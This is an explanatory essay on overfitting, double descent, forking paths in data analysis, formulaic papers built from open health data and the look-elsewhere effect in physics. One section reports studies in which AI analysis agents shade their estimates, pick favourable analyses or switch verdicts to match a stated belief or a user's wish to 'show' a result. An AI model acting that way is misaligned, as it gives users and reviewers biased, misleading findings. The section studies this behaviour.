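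Douglas and Magnus's survey *State of the field* discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted results that she already had. Her lie seems to undermine her evidence, which would be puzzling if predicting results and accommodating known ones supported a theory equally well. Weak predictivism can explain this reaction, because the lie hides how much she may have adjusted the theory to fit the results.

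This moderate view matters in practice when data are plentiful. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, the study was likely to find some strong correlations by chance. A reader can't tell from any one of those correlations how many others the researchers examined. The worry that a correlation was picked from many doesn't arise if the researchers predicted it beforehand.

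### Networks that fitted random labels

By the 2010s, engineers were successfully using neural networks with far more parameters than training examples. A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a prediction through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the parameters of those calculations to reduce the error. These networks had such large capacity that the classical guarantees were useless. One possible explanation for their success was that training could reach only a small, simple subset of the networks the parameters allowed.

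Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues made this explanation very hard to defend in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and ships, and replaced the training labels with random ones. With the same training settings, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on new images was 90%, the same as random guessing. With the true labels, networks of the same kind also fitted the training images closely but made few errors on new ones.

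With random labels, the error on the training images was close to zero, but the error on new images had to be around 90% because nothing can predict random labels. This generalisation gap would have been small if training could reach only a simple set of networks.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off regularisation, the usual techniques for giving up some fit to keep a model simple. The networks still predicted real labels very well, though slightly less accurately. They therefore predicted well without being simple in the classical sense or giving up fit for simplicity.

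Researchers often call this "benign overfitting". Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, in *Deep learning* (2021), use "overfitting" literally, for fitting data more closely than one should expect to, whether or not predictions suffer. In its usual sense, the word implies poor predictions, which makes "benign overfitting" a contradiction, and Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation". *What is overfitting* (2021) argues that the phenomenon is puzzling only to people who expect simpler models to generalise better, but that they shouldn't give up this intuition lightly.

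### How a perfect fit can still predict

The gardener's original table, in which the four fertilised plants averaged 63 cm and the other four 55 cm, is enough to show how this works. Measure each height from the overall average of 59 cm, and let x be 1 for a fertilised plant and −1 for an unfertilised one. Then give the equation one parameter, b, that all the plants share, and a private parameter, c, for each plant:

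height − 59 = b × x + c

This equation has nine parameters for eight plants. Every value of b allows a perfect fit, because the private parameters can make up any difference. A new plant has no private parameter, so the prediction for it depends only on b.

| b | Sum of squared parameters | Prediction for a new fertilised plant | Prediction for a new unfertilised plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 188 | 59 cm | 59 cm |
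| 3.56 | 74 | 62.6 cm | 55.4 cm |
| 100 | 83,788 | 159 cm | −41 cm |

All three rows fit the eight plants perfectly, but their predictions are very different. Choosing the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters gives b = 3.56, and its predictions are within half a centimetre of the two group averages. This rule contains no information about tomatoes, but it works because a modest b accounts for part of every plant's height, so the private parameters can be smaller. The private parameters account for the random variation in individual plants, and they can't affect any new prediction.

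In a real network, all the cases share the same parameters. But when a model has far more parameters than cases, it can fit each accident through many tiny adjustments, which are unlikely to add up to much for a new case. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin found that in some linear models and simplified networks, the fitted function splits into a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the rest of the training data.

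The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, can produce this preference for small parameters without anyone programming it in. The method repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error on a few examples. Zhang and colleagues showed that in linear models it settles on the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters.

### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu and colleagues measured how prediction error changes as models grow. They tested neural networks, decision trees and combinations of models. The error on new cases first fell and then rose, as expected from the bias-variance decomposition. It peaked around the interpolation threshold, where the model becomes just flexible enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that, the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues called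 this curve double descent, though others had described it by 1989.

A calculation with linear equations gives the same shape. Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1, so always guessing its average gives an average squared error of 1. An analyst has 20 cases and fits an equation to some number of measurements of each case, choosing the smallest parameters when many equations fit perfectly. The table's second column shows the average squared error on new cases when every measurement is the outcome plus noise that also has a variance of 1. The third column shows the same error when the measurements are unrelated to the outcome.

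| Measurements | Error with rough copies | Error with unrelated measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 1.90 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 19 |
| 25 | about 0.23 | 6 |
| 100 | about 0.02 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | about 0.004 | 1.02 |

With 20 measurements, exactly one equation fits the data perfectly. The analyst has to accept it however extreme its parameters are, and the average error is infinite. With 25 measurements, many equations fit perfectly, so the preference for small parameters starts to matter. With 1,000 rough copies, the preferred equation gives each copy a small and similar weight, which averages out their errors.

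The last column shows the limits of double descent when the measurements are unrelated to the outcome. Adding hundreds of them eventually undoes most of the damage that the first few did, but the error never falls below 1 because there is nothing to learn.

### Whether known theory explains it

Zhang and colleagues concluded that understanding these networks would require rethinking generalisation. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that no such rethinking is needed. He thinks a good model combines great flexibility with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others.

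Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with a penalty on each parameter that grows with the power of x it multiplies, so the fitted curve uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. A polynomial of degree 150 with this penalty gave reasonable curves for structured data and could still fit pure noise. Wilson also compared a quadratic with ordinary and penalised polynomials of degree 15 on three problems. The penalised polynomial predicted at least as well as the others at every sample size. Because a model like this can have both low bias and low variance, Wilson considers "bias-variance trade-off" a misnomer.

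Wilson also points to a theorem whose basic ideas are decades old. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for every model on a list that:

error rate on new cases ≤ error rate on fitted cases + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of cases and P is a weight that the analyst gives each model before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. One choice is to halve the weight for every extra bit in the model's compressed file. The bound then depends on the fitted model's compressed size, not directly on its number of parameters.

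Suppose a network fits 50,000 training images perfectly. If its file compresses to one kilobyte, the theorem limits its error on new images to about 24%. If it has a million incompressible 32-bit parameters, the limit is about 1,500%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. For real networks with millions of parameters, researchers have used a refined version of the theorem to prove, with 95% confidence, that the error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%.

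This approach also handles the random labels correctly. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them will almost never compress to much less than that. The limit on its error then exceeds 100%. The network's capacity can't distinguish the two cases, because it is the same for both sets of labels.

Wilson explains double descent in a similar way. Beyond the interpolation threshold, larger networks tend to be more compressible after training, apparently because simple solutions take up a growing share of the parameter settings that fit the training data. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit the data, and it generalised about as well as networks trained normally. The training method therefore can't be the only reason networks tend towards simple solutions.

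Sterkenburg and colleagues think this leaves something unexplained. The classical theorems apply to sets of models and hold for any source of data. In the newer explanations, individual models predict well because they are simple, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe a model. A curve with a short formula in one notation can have a long one in another. They accept that bounds like Wilson's exist, but point out that the bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen weights, which is an assumption about the data.

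The two papers disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the mathematics. Once someone has trained and compressed a network, the theorem gives a valid reason to expect good predictions, whatever produced the data. But it doesn't explain why photographs of cats and ships lead to compressible networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible answers, including that the world is simple or that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The most concrete answer, from Robert Batterman and James Woodward, is that natural images have statistical regularities that networks are well suited to exploit.

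No one has a general rule for when a perfect fit will be harmless. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that researchers understand about 95% of double descent, but says that determining in general when fitting noise is harmful remains a big unsolved challenge. In practice, fitting noise often does a little harm.

### Which preferences suit which data

More cases reduce overfitting in a fixed model, and even a model that can fit anything may predict well if it favours the right solutions among those that fit. Flexible models and large amounts of data therefore do not inevitably lead to overfitting. The classical warning still applies to equations with nearly as many parameters as cases, and to flexible models that do not favour the right solutions.

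A perfect fit to the training data also no longer shows how well a model will predict new data. Suppose 10% of the labels in a data set are wrong at random. A network that fits all of them has a training error of zero, but it will disagree with at least 10% of new labels from the same source, however many cases it was trained on. The only direct way to check its predictions is to test it on data kept out of the fitting, and researchers can misuse those data too.

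Large models are biased toward small parameters, smooth functions and short descriptions. Engineers add other biases when they design a network. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same calculation to every part of an image, which in effect assumes that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. This assumption is much weaker than a theory of cats, but like a theory, it makes most possible patterns less likely to be chosen.

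Damien Teney and colleagues found in 2025 that standard networks' preference for simplicity is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, including learning from tables of variables.

A preference for small parameters can work badly when only one variable matters. Suppose one of 1,000 independent variables completely determines an outcome and the other 999 are irrelevant. With 20 cases, the perfect fit with the smallest parameters spreads the effect over all 1,000 variables and recovers, on average, only 2% of the relevant variable's true effect. A search for the strongest single correlation would find the right variable. But if the outcome depended a little on all 1,000 variables, that search would miss nearly all of their combined effect.

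## More ways to analyse the same data

Chance findings can also become more common without any new rows or columns in the data. To test whether a fertiliser works, a researcher has to decide what to measure, which plants to exclude, which groups to compare and which other variables to control for. Each decision adds more ways to test the same hypothesis.

### Counting the paths

Suppose the gardener grows 800 plants, half in clay pots and half in plastic, and randomly chooses half the plants in each type of pot to receive an inert fertiliser. The gardener can compare the heights of fertilised and unfertilised plants across the whole group, in clay pots only or in plastic pots only, and can make the same three comparisons for leaf count and weight of fruit. The table assumes the three outcomes are unrelated.

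| Comparisons available | Number | Chance that at least one is significant |
|---|---|---|
| Height in all plants | 1 | 5% |
| Height in all plants, in clay pots or in plastic pots | 3 | 11.5% |
| The same three for height, leaves and fruit | 9 | 31% |

If the gardener can also choose whether to drop plants that wilted and whether to adjust for starting height, there are 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 analyses. Most of the extra ones use nearly the same data as the original nine, so the risk of a false positive rises more slowly than the number of analyses.

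A gardener who runs many of these tests and reports the best one is p-hacking, or searching through analyses for a small p-value. But Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that the same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one analysis. Suppose the gardener plots the data, notices that the fertilised plants in plastic pots have heavier fruit, reasons that plastic keeps the soil moist and so helps roots absorb nutrients, and tests only the plants in plastic. If the plants in clay had done better, the gardener would have tested those instead and probably found an equally good reason. If the gardener always tests whichever of the nine comparisons looks strongest, that single test has a 31% chance of a false positive.

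In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman (2018) recounts an economics student asking him whether forking paths were just multiple testing. The arithmetic is the same, but a researcher who ran nine tests can count and correct for them, which isn't possible for someone who ran only one. Gelman (2016) argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that a valid p-value requires knowing which analyses the researcher would have done if the data had been different. Hardly any researchers can know this unless they wrote down a plan beforehand.

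Some choices that depend on the data are harmless. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, gives the example of a researcher who transforms a variable because its values are skewed. In a randomised experiment, this does not raise the error rate if the researcher decides before learning which subjects got the treatment, because every possible random assignment is still equally likely. The error rate rises when the choice depends on how the treated and untreated groups differ.

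### Twenty-nine teams and one question

In a project published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked them whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. One team therefore estimated that dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card, and another that their odds were almost three times as high.

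The teams shared one data set, so chance differences between samples can't explain the spread. Allen and Peterson (2026) report in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that the teams' expertise and prior beliefs didn't explain it either. The answers depended on ordinary choices, such as which variables to control for. The 20-to-nine split exaggerates the teams' disagreement, though, because two nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold.

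A larger project gave 73 teams the same survey data on immigration and support for social policy. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* reports that no two teams got the same set of numbers or made the same major decisions. The organisers tried to catalogue every decision but could explain less than 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results.

### Was the question too vague?

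Some of this disagreement may come from the question rather than the analysis. "Does immigration reduce support for social policy?" doesn't specify the policies, the people or the time period, so two teams can answer different versions of it and both be right.

Good evidence supports this objection. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* leaves the immigration project out of a comparison of such studies, because the teams reported several results for one hypothesis and it was unclear which to use. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* describes similar complaints about a project on religion and well-being, where some teams used methods that did not naturally produce the kind of number the organisers wanted.

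Bertran and colleagues tested the objection by having AI agents all estimate the same quantity. These agents are programs built on language models that write and run their own analysis code. For the red-card data, for example, every agent had to estimate how much the probability of a red card differed between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. The estimates still varied. On a question about television news and political views, they ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that another AI system had checked and passed.

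The agents disagreed less when Bertran and colleagues gave them one human team's documented method for the red-card data. The agents could depart from the method for good reason, but their estimates clustered around that team's original answer. So part of the spread comes from the vague question, and much of the rest comes from unstated choices of method.

Writing down the method makes people agree, but it doesn't show that the method is right. According to *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, the theories behind a study rarely give much guidance on how to analyse the data. A more detailed theory would rule out some of the possible analyses.

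### Do AI systems hunt for significance?

AI agents let researchers repeat an analysis thousands of times while changing only the instructions. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four language models, three data sets and five prompts. Depending on the prompt, they gave the agent neutral instructions, told it the hypothesis was implausible, told it the hypothesis was plausible, asked it to find supporting analyses within conventional practice, or openly encouraged it to p-hack.

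The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the last prompt than with the sceptical one, depending on the data set. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses produced under the strongest prompt, compared with 23% under the neutral one. This screening reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

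In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), a stated belief was enough to influence the results that AI agents reported. Before analysing immigration data, twenty agents received a short paragraph expressing a pro-immigration view and another twenty received one expressing an anti-immigration view. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 to report. Miao and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other questions, including whether coffee is good for health.

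On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained. In all four experiments, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they chose what to try next. They then widened the gap by reporting results that suited their assigned beliefs.

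The instructions may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. An agent told to fit 100 models and pick one already has many results to choose from, so even a mild preference can affect its choice.

Reviewers would have trouble catching this. Of the 160 reports, 86% passed an AI review for major errors. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers accepted 31, though the reviewers often disagreed. Each analysis cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes.

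Neither experiment shows which answers were wrong, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on these attitudes. Allen and Peterson avoided this problem by inventing data on 50 hospitals, some of which merged. After a merger, prices rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and did not change in three others. They gave the data to 14 language models with a neutral prompt, a prompt that began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices post merger", or a prompt that asked for the opposite conclusion. Together with a parallel version about shops, the experiment produced 2,160 responses.

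The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often shifted their estimates most when asked to show no effect. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reported much smaller price rises. Allen and Peterson argue that an assistant can present a finding sympathetically without changing the estimate, even if a user who asks to "show" something wants the case for one side.

An agent can also change its verdict without changing its analysis. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which a prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same statistics but changed which results it reported.

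These experiments tested models from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may behave differently. Researchers also wrote the prompts to provoke bias, so the experiments can't show how often ordinary users get biased results, though there is some evidence that real users try to get them. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI assistant for A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. One user asked it whether there were any valid reasons to remove a date from the data. The assistant's team now audits sessions for searches across outcomes or time periods, exclusions added after the fact, and experiments extended after someone has seen the results.

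AI agents can produce false positives even without pressure. In one example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces 425 hypothesis-testing tasks, GPT-5.4 detected outliers in the data, used an ordinary linear regression anyway and reported an effect that wasn't there.

### Formulaic papers from open health data

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years. Its latest release has more than 700 variables, and anyone can download it. Seven hundred variables form about 245,000 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would be significant at a threshold of 0.05, and a researcher could write a paper about any of them.

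In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two databases for papers of this kind, looking for titles that contained "NHANES", a word such as "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and kept studies that linked a single predictor to a health condition. They found 341, published in 147 journals.

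| Period | Papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

Twenty-eight of the papers each reported a significant association between depression and another variable, such as vitamin C intake, blood cadmium or an overactive bladder. None corrected for the associations tested in the other 27. When Suchak and colleagues applied a false discovery rate correction to all 28 associations, 13 remained significant.

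That number depends heavily on the method. Suchak and colleagues used the strict version of the correction, which allows for any dependence between tests. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have kept all 28 results, because the largest p-value was 0.044, below the limit of 0.05 for the last of 28. Neither version can account for associations that researchers tested and didn't publish. If depression were unrelated to all 700 variables, testing them all would still produce about 35 significant results.

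The p-values are a better clue. Thirteen of the 28, or 46%, lie between 0.02 and 0.05. About 60% of false positives should fall in that range, but only about 15% of true positives from tests with 80% power. The list therefore looks like a mixture of real associations and false positives, though low power could also explain some of the higher p-values.

Researchers can also choose which years to analyse. The data from 1999 to 2018 come from ten surveys, so there are 55 ways to choose one or more consecutive surveys. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available years. Two of the others linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed from 1999. Suchak and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had tried other years first.

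An association that survives correction may still be crud in Meehl's sense. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found three NHANES papers linking low vitamin D to depression. A more careful analysis of the same survey adjusted for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food, and the link disappeared. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, compared with two for the more careful one.

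Many papers also repeat one another. Maupin and colleagues identified 411 papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that analysed the same predictor and outcome as another NHANES paper. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year reported the same association between kidney disease and scores for diet and lifestyle. Because all six drew on the same survey, they are much weaker evidence than six replications in different people would be.

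Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools have helped paper mills, which sell ready-made papers, but the evidence is indirect. The increase began in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November, so chatbots can't have started it, although they may have sped it up. Maupin and colleagues showed that this was possible by using language models to rewrite published NHANES papers. Each rewrite took about two hours, and none of the three exceeded the usual warning level for text copied from any one source.

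### What journals and data owners can do

Suchak and colleagues want journals to reject formulaic papers before sending them to reviewers, and offer a standard rejection letter. They also want data owners to require an application number for each project, as UK Biobank does for its health and genetic data on British volunteers.

Requiring researchers to apply for data doesn't solve the whole problem. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, which the journal introduced in 2025, cites warnings about a flood of poor papers based on UK Biobank as well. These papers use genetic variants as stand-ins for something like diet or weight and link them to a disease, often without explaining why the two should be connected. Such studies can often use published summary results, which don't require an application.

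Maupin and colleagues note that some publishers have acted against the misuse of open health data, but suspect that this sent poor submissions elsewhere rather than reducing their number.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

If AI makes hypotheses easier to produce, scientists may accumulate more than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu.

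A survey records what scientists believe about their own work, so it can't establish how many hypotheses they have, whether the new ones are any good, or whether AI caused the increase. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, ran the study with a group at MIT, though a growing backlog does little to promote their products.

The backlog of untested hypotheses is harmless in itself, but scientists may be tempted to test them in the fastest way. A laboratory experiment takes months, while an AI agent can test a hypothesis on NHANES data within hours. If the new hypotheses are also less plausible on average than the old ones, a larger share of the significant results will be false.

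### The case for keeping data open

Open data also make it possible to find these mistakes. Anyone who doubts the vitamin D papers can download the survey data and check the results, as in the careful analysis. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* warns about misuse of NHANES but also credits it with many important studies. Closing access to the data would obstruct honest researchers and critics, and paper mills could move to another database.

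Easier analysis also helps critics. Jessica (2026) points out in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on Gelman's blog, that anyone can now ask an AI agent to replicate a paper and rerun its analysis under many reasonable variations. Miao and colleagues propose summarising the results with the m-value, the share of plausible analyses that would give a claim at least as extreme as the published one. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value of 5% or less. This suggests that some results were reported selectively, or that people consider analyses that AI agents don't.

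The m-value would help guard against picking one lucky analysis out of hundreds, but not against a mistake that nearly all the analyses share. If every rerun of the vitamin D papers controlled for age, sex and smoking but not for diet, they would all show the same misleading link between vitamin D and depression. To include diet, someone has to suspect that people who eat badly are more likely both to lack vitamin D and to be depressed.

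## Physics: searching many places for a new particle

Medical researchers can rarely say how many analyses they and their colleagues might have tried on the same survey. Particle physicists also search enormous data sets for unusual patterns, but they can use the Standard Model to calculate in detail what their detectors should record if there are no new particles. They can therefore simulate that data, search it in the same way as the real data, and count the impressive patterns that turn up by chance.

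### A bump in a mass spectrum

Many particles decay so quickly that a detector records only what they decay into. If a particle decays into two photons, physicists can calculate its mass from the photons' energies and the angle between them. They do this for every pair of photons and plot the results as a histogram called a mass spectrum. Ordinary processes also produce pairs of photons, and these form a smooth background that slopes down towards higher masses. A new particle would add a bump at its own mass.

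Suppose a physicist finds a bump, an excess of events at some mass. The local p-value is the probability that the background alone would produce at least as large an excess at that particular mass. This is the right p-value if a theory predicted the mass beforehand. A physicist who searches a whole range and picks the largest bump needs the global p-value, which is the probability that the background alone would produce at least as large an excess anywhere in the range. The difference between the two is called the look-elsewhere effect, and it is measured by the trial factor, which is the global p-value divided by the local one.

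Grosso and colleagues give an example with 100,000 simulated events and no new particle. The largest bump has a local p-value of about 0.017, which would count as significant in most sciences. Its global p-value is about 0.65, because most spectra of this kind contain a bump at least that large somewhere. The ratio of the two p-values, called the trial factor, is about 38.

Physicists usually convert p-values into standard deviations, or sigma, so 3 sigma means a z of 3. They count only excesses, not deficits, so the p-value for 3 sigma is 0.00135 instead of 0.0027.

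### Where five sigma came from

Physicists normally claim a discovery only at 5 sigma. Grosso and colleagues trace the reasoning to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. At the time, physicists were announcing many new particles on the strength of bumps in histograms, and many of the claims failed when someone repeated the experiment. Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, which is enough to account for a lot of false discoveries:

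| Size of bump | Chance from background alone | Expected number among 100,000 bumps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1 in 740 | 135 |
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | 3 |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03, or one every 35 years |

Rosenfeld advised experimenters to treat any bump below about 5 sigma as a reason to repeat the experiment. He also thought physicists made flukes look more significant by choosing how to analyse the data after seeing it, and wrote that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm" to turn 2 or 3 sigma into 4 or 5.

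The physicist Luis Alvarez described a program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred fake ones simulated from a smooth curve with no bumps. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the fakes as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one. Barlow (2019), in *Practical statistics for particle physics*, similarly asks students how many peaks they can see in a histogram of purely random data. With 100 bins, there is a 63% chance that at least one bin has a p-value below 0.01.

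Five sigma also offers some protection against faulty measurements, as *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* (Lyons, 2013) explains. If most of a result's uncertainty comes from the instruments, and physicists have estimated it at half its true size, a 5 sigma result is really a 2.5 sigma one, and its p-value is about 20,000 times larger. But no threshold can guarantee that a result is right. An experiment called DAMA has reported a yearly variation in its signal, as dark matter might cause, at 8.9 sigma. *What Makes A Discovery?* (Hooper, 2023) notes that very few physicists believe DAMA has detected dark matter, because other experiments found nothing. Chance can hardly explain an 8.9 sigma result, so the cause is more likely an unknown error.

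### Counting the places

In 1968 nobody could calculate the trial factor for an individual search. Today physicists can simulate the background many times and record the largest bump in each simulated spectrum. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing*, point out that this removes the need for a separate correction. In their view, the look-elsewhere effect is the mismatch created by comparing the largest of many bumps with what chance would produce at one fixed mass. But a 5 sigma bump is so rare that measuring its probability this way takes about ten million simulated searches.

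Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a way to do it with about a hundred:

1. At each mass, calculate how much better the data fit a background with a particle than a background without one. Call this improvement q. A local excess of Z sigma has a q of about Z².
2. Plot q against mass for each of 100 simulated backgrounds, and count how often the curve rises through a low level, such as 0.5. In Gross and Vitells's example this happens 4.34 times per simulation on average.
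3. Use a formula that the statistician Robert Davies derived to calculate how often the curve would rise through a much higher level. The expected number shrinks in proportion to e^(−q/2).
4. Add the small chance that the curve is already above that level at the start of the range. The total is very close to the global p-value when the excess is large.

From the 4.34 crossings, Gross and Vitells calculate that the spectrum behaves as if it had 5.58 independent regions. If N is this number, then:

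trial factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × N × Z

| Local significance | Trial factor | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 22 | 1.9 sigma |
| 4 sigma | 29 | 3.1 sigma |
| 5 sigma | 36 | 4.3 sigma |

The trial factor is much larger than 5.58 because the search also varies the bump's position within each region to find the best fit. This adjustment has a greater effect for larger excesses, so the trial factor grows with the local significance. Gross and Vitells checked the method against about a million simulations, and the two agreed closely for large excesses.

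The number of regions is roughly the width of the search range divided by the width of the bump. A more precise detector measures narrower bumps, so there are more places for a fluke to appear. The number also depends on what physicists count as "elsewhere". Grosso and colleagues note that a 3 sigma excess may excite the graduate student who found it but not the head of an experiment that runs hundreds of searches. In practice, physicists correct only for the places covered by one analysis and rely on the high threshold to allow for the rest.

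Physicists don't correct for the number of masses they test when they rule a particle out. A particle has only one mass, so they can wrongly exclude it only at that mass, however many they test.

### The Higgs boson and the 750 GeV excess

ATLAS and CMS are two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, each with its own team. In 2012 both teams found an excess at a mass of about 125 GeV, roughly 133 times the mass of a proton. This excess came from the Higgs boson, which physicists had predicted in the 1960s. In December 2015 both teams reported an excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV, where nobody had predicted anything.

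| Excess | ATLAS local | ATLAS global | CMS local | CMS global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | 5.9 sigma | 5.1 sigma | 5.0 sigma | 4.6 sigma |
| 750 GeV | 3.9 sigma | 2.1 sigma | 3.4 sigma | 1.6 sigma |

ATLAS searched for the Higgs between 110 and 600 GeV. Correcting for the many masses searched lowered the significance from 5.9 to 5.1 sigma, as *Observation of a new particle in the search for the Standard Model Higgs boson* (2012) describes. This drop implies that the correction multiplied the p-value by about 100, a number called the trial factor. Zhang and colleagues put the trial factor at about 26, but that would have left 5.3 sigma.

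The correction lowered the significance of the 750 GeV excess by more. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV with the ATLAS detector* (2016) varied the width of the possible particle as well as its mass, which gave random fluctuations more ways to look like a signal. Its figures imply a trial factor of about 370. The CMS figures in the table include older data from collisions at a lower energy. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) reports that the global significance was below 1 sigma in the new CMS data alone.

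Physicists were excited because two experiments had an excess in the same place. Within weeks, *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the combined global significance above 3 sigma and called the excess strong evidence for new physics. Hooper treats one experiment as confirming the other, multiplies the CMS local p-value by the ATLAS global one, and gets about 5 in a million, or 4.6 sigma.

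That calculation overstates the evidence, because many pairs of p-values have a product that small (0.001 and 0.005, for example, or 0.00001 and 0.5). Ronald Fisher's standard correction raises the probability to about 7 in 100,000, or 3.8 sigma. Hooper then supposes that physicists had run 10,000 comparable searches, which would give a 5% chance of a coincidence like this in at least one. With Fisher's correction, the chance is about 50%.

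Strumia (2016), in *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess*, shows how much depends on the definition of "elsewhere". He put the combined local excess at about 4 sigma and suggested three possible trial factors, which give very different chances of such a fluke:

| Places counted | Trial factor | Chance of at least one such fluke |
|---|---|---|
| Other masses in the same data | 100 | 0.3% |
| Similar data sets as well | 1,000 | 3% |
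| Repeated searches over past decades as well | 10,000 | 27% |

Another problem was the background, which ATLAS described with a curve that had two adjustable parameters. In *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2 Diphoton Data*, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) argued that the many photon pairs at low masses determined this curve almost entirely, so it could easily be too low at 750 GeV. When they used a curve with four parameters, the local significance fell from 3.9 to 2 sigma. Overfitting can produce false patterns, but here a background model that was too simple may have produced one. But a more flexible curve can absorb part of a real signal, and there were too few photon pairs above 750 GeV to show which curve was right.

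ATLAS settled the matter in 2016, when it collected nearly four times as much data as in 2015 and found no significant excess (*Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, 2016).

### Many models and no prediction

Theorists had plenty of models to explain the excess. By Hooper's count, they posted roughly 500 papers about it in the months after its announcement. Strumia's review, which he wrote before the excess disappeared, cites some 370.

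In some models the particle was elementary, and in others it was made of smaller particles bound by a new force. Some models had two particles with nearly the same mass, and in others each "photon" was a cluster of photons too close together for the detector to separate. In the most popular kind of model, which Strumia calls "everybody's model", the new particle came with other undiscovered particles that allowed it to turn into photons. Theorists could choose the number of these extra particles and adjust their masses and charges until the model produced the observed number of photon pairs.

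Strumia shows that existing data already excluded some of these models. If the particle decayed through known particles such as top quarks, for instance, it would have produced far more pairs of top quarks than physicists had seen. Most of the surviving models predicted other decays that physicists could look for. But physicists had fitted these models to the excess after seeing it, so the good fit was very weak evidence that the particle existed.

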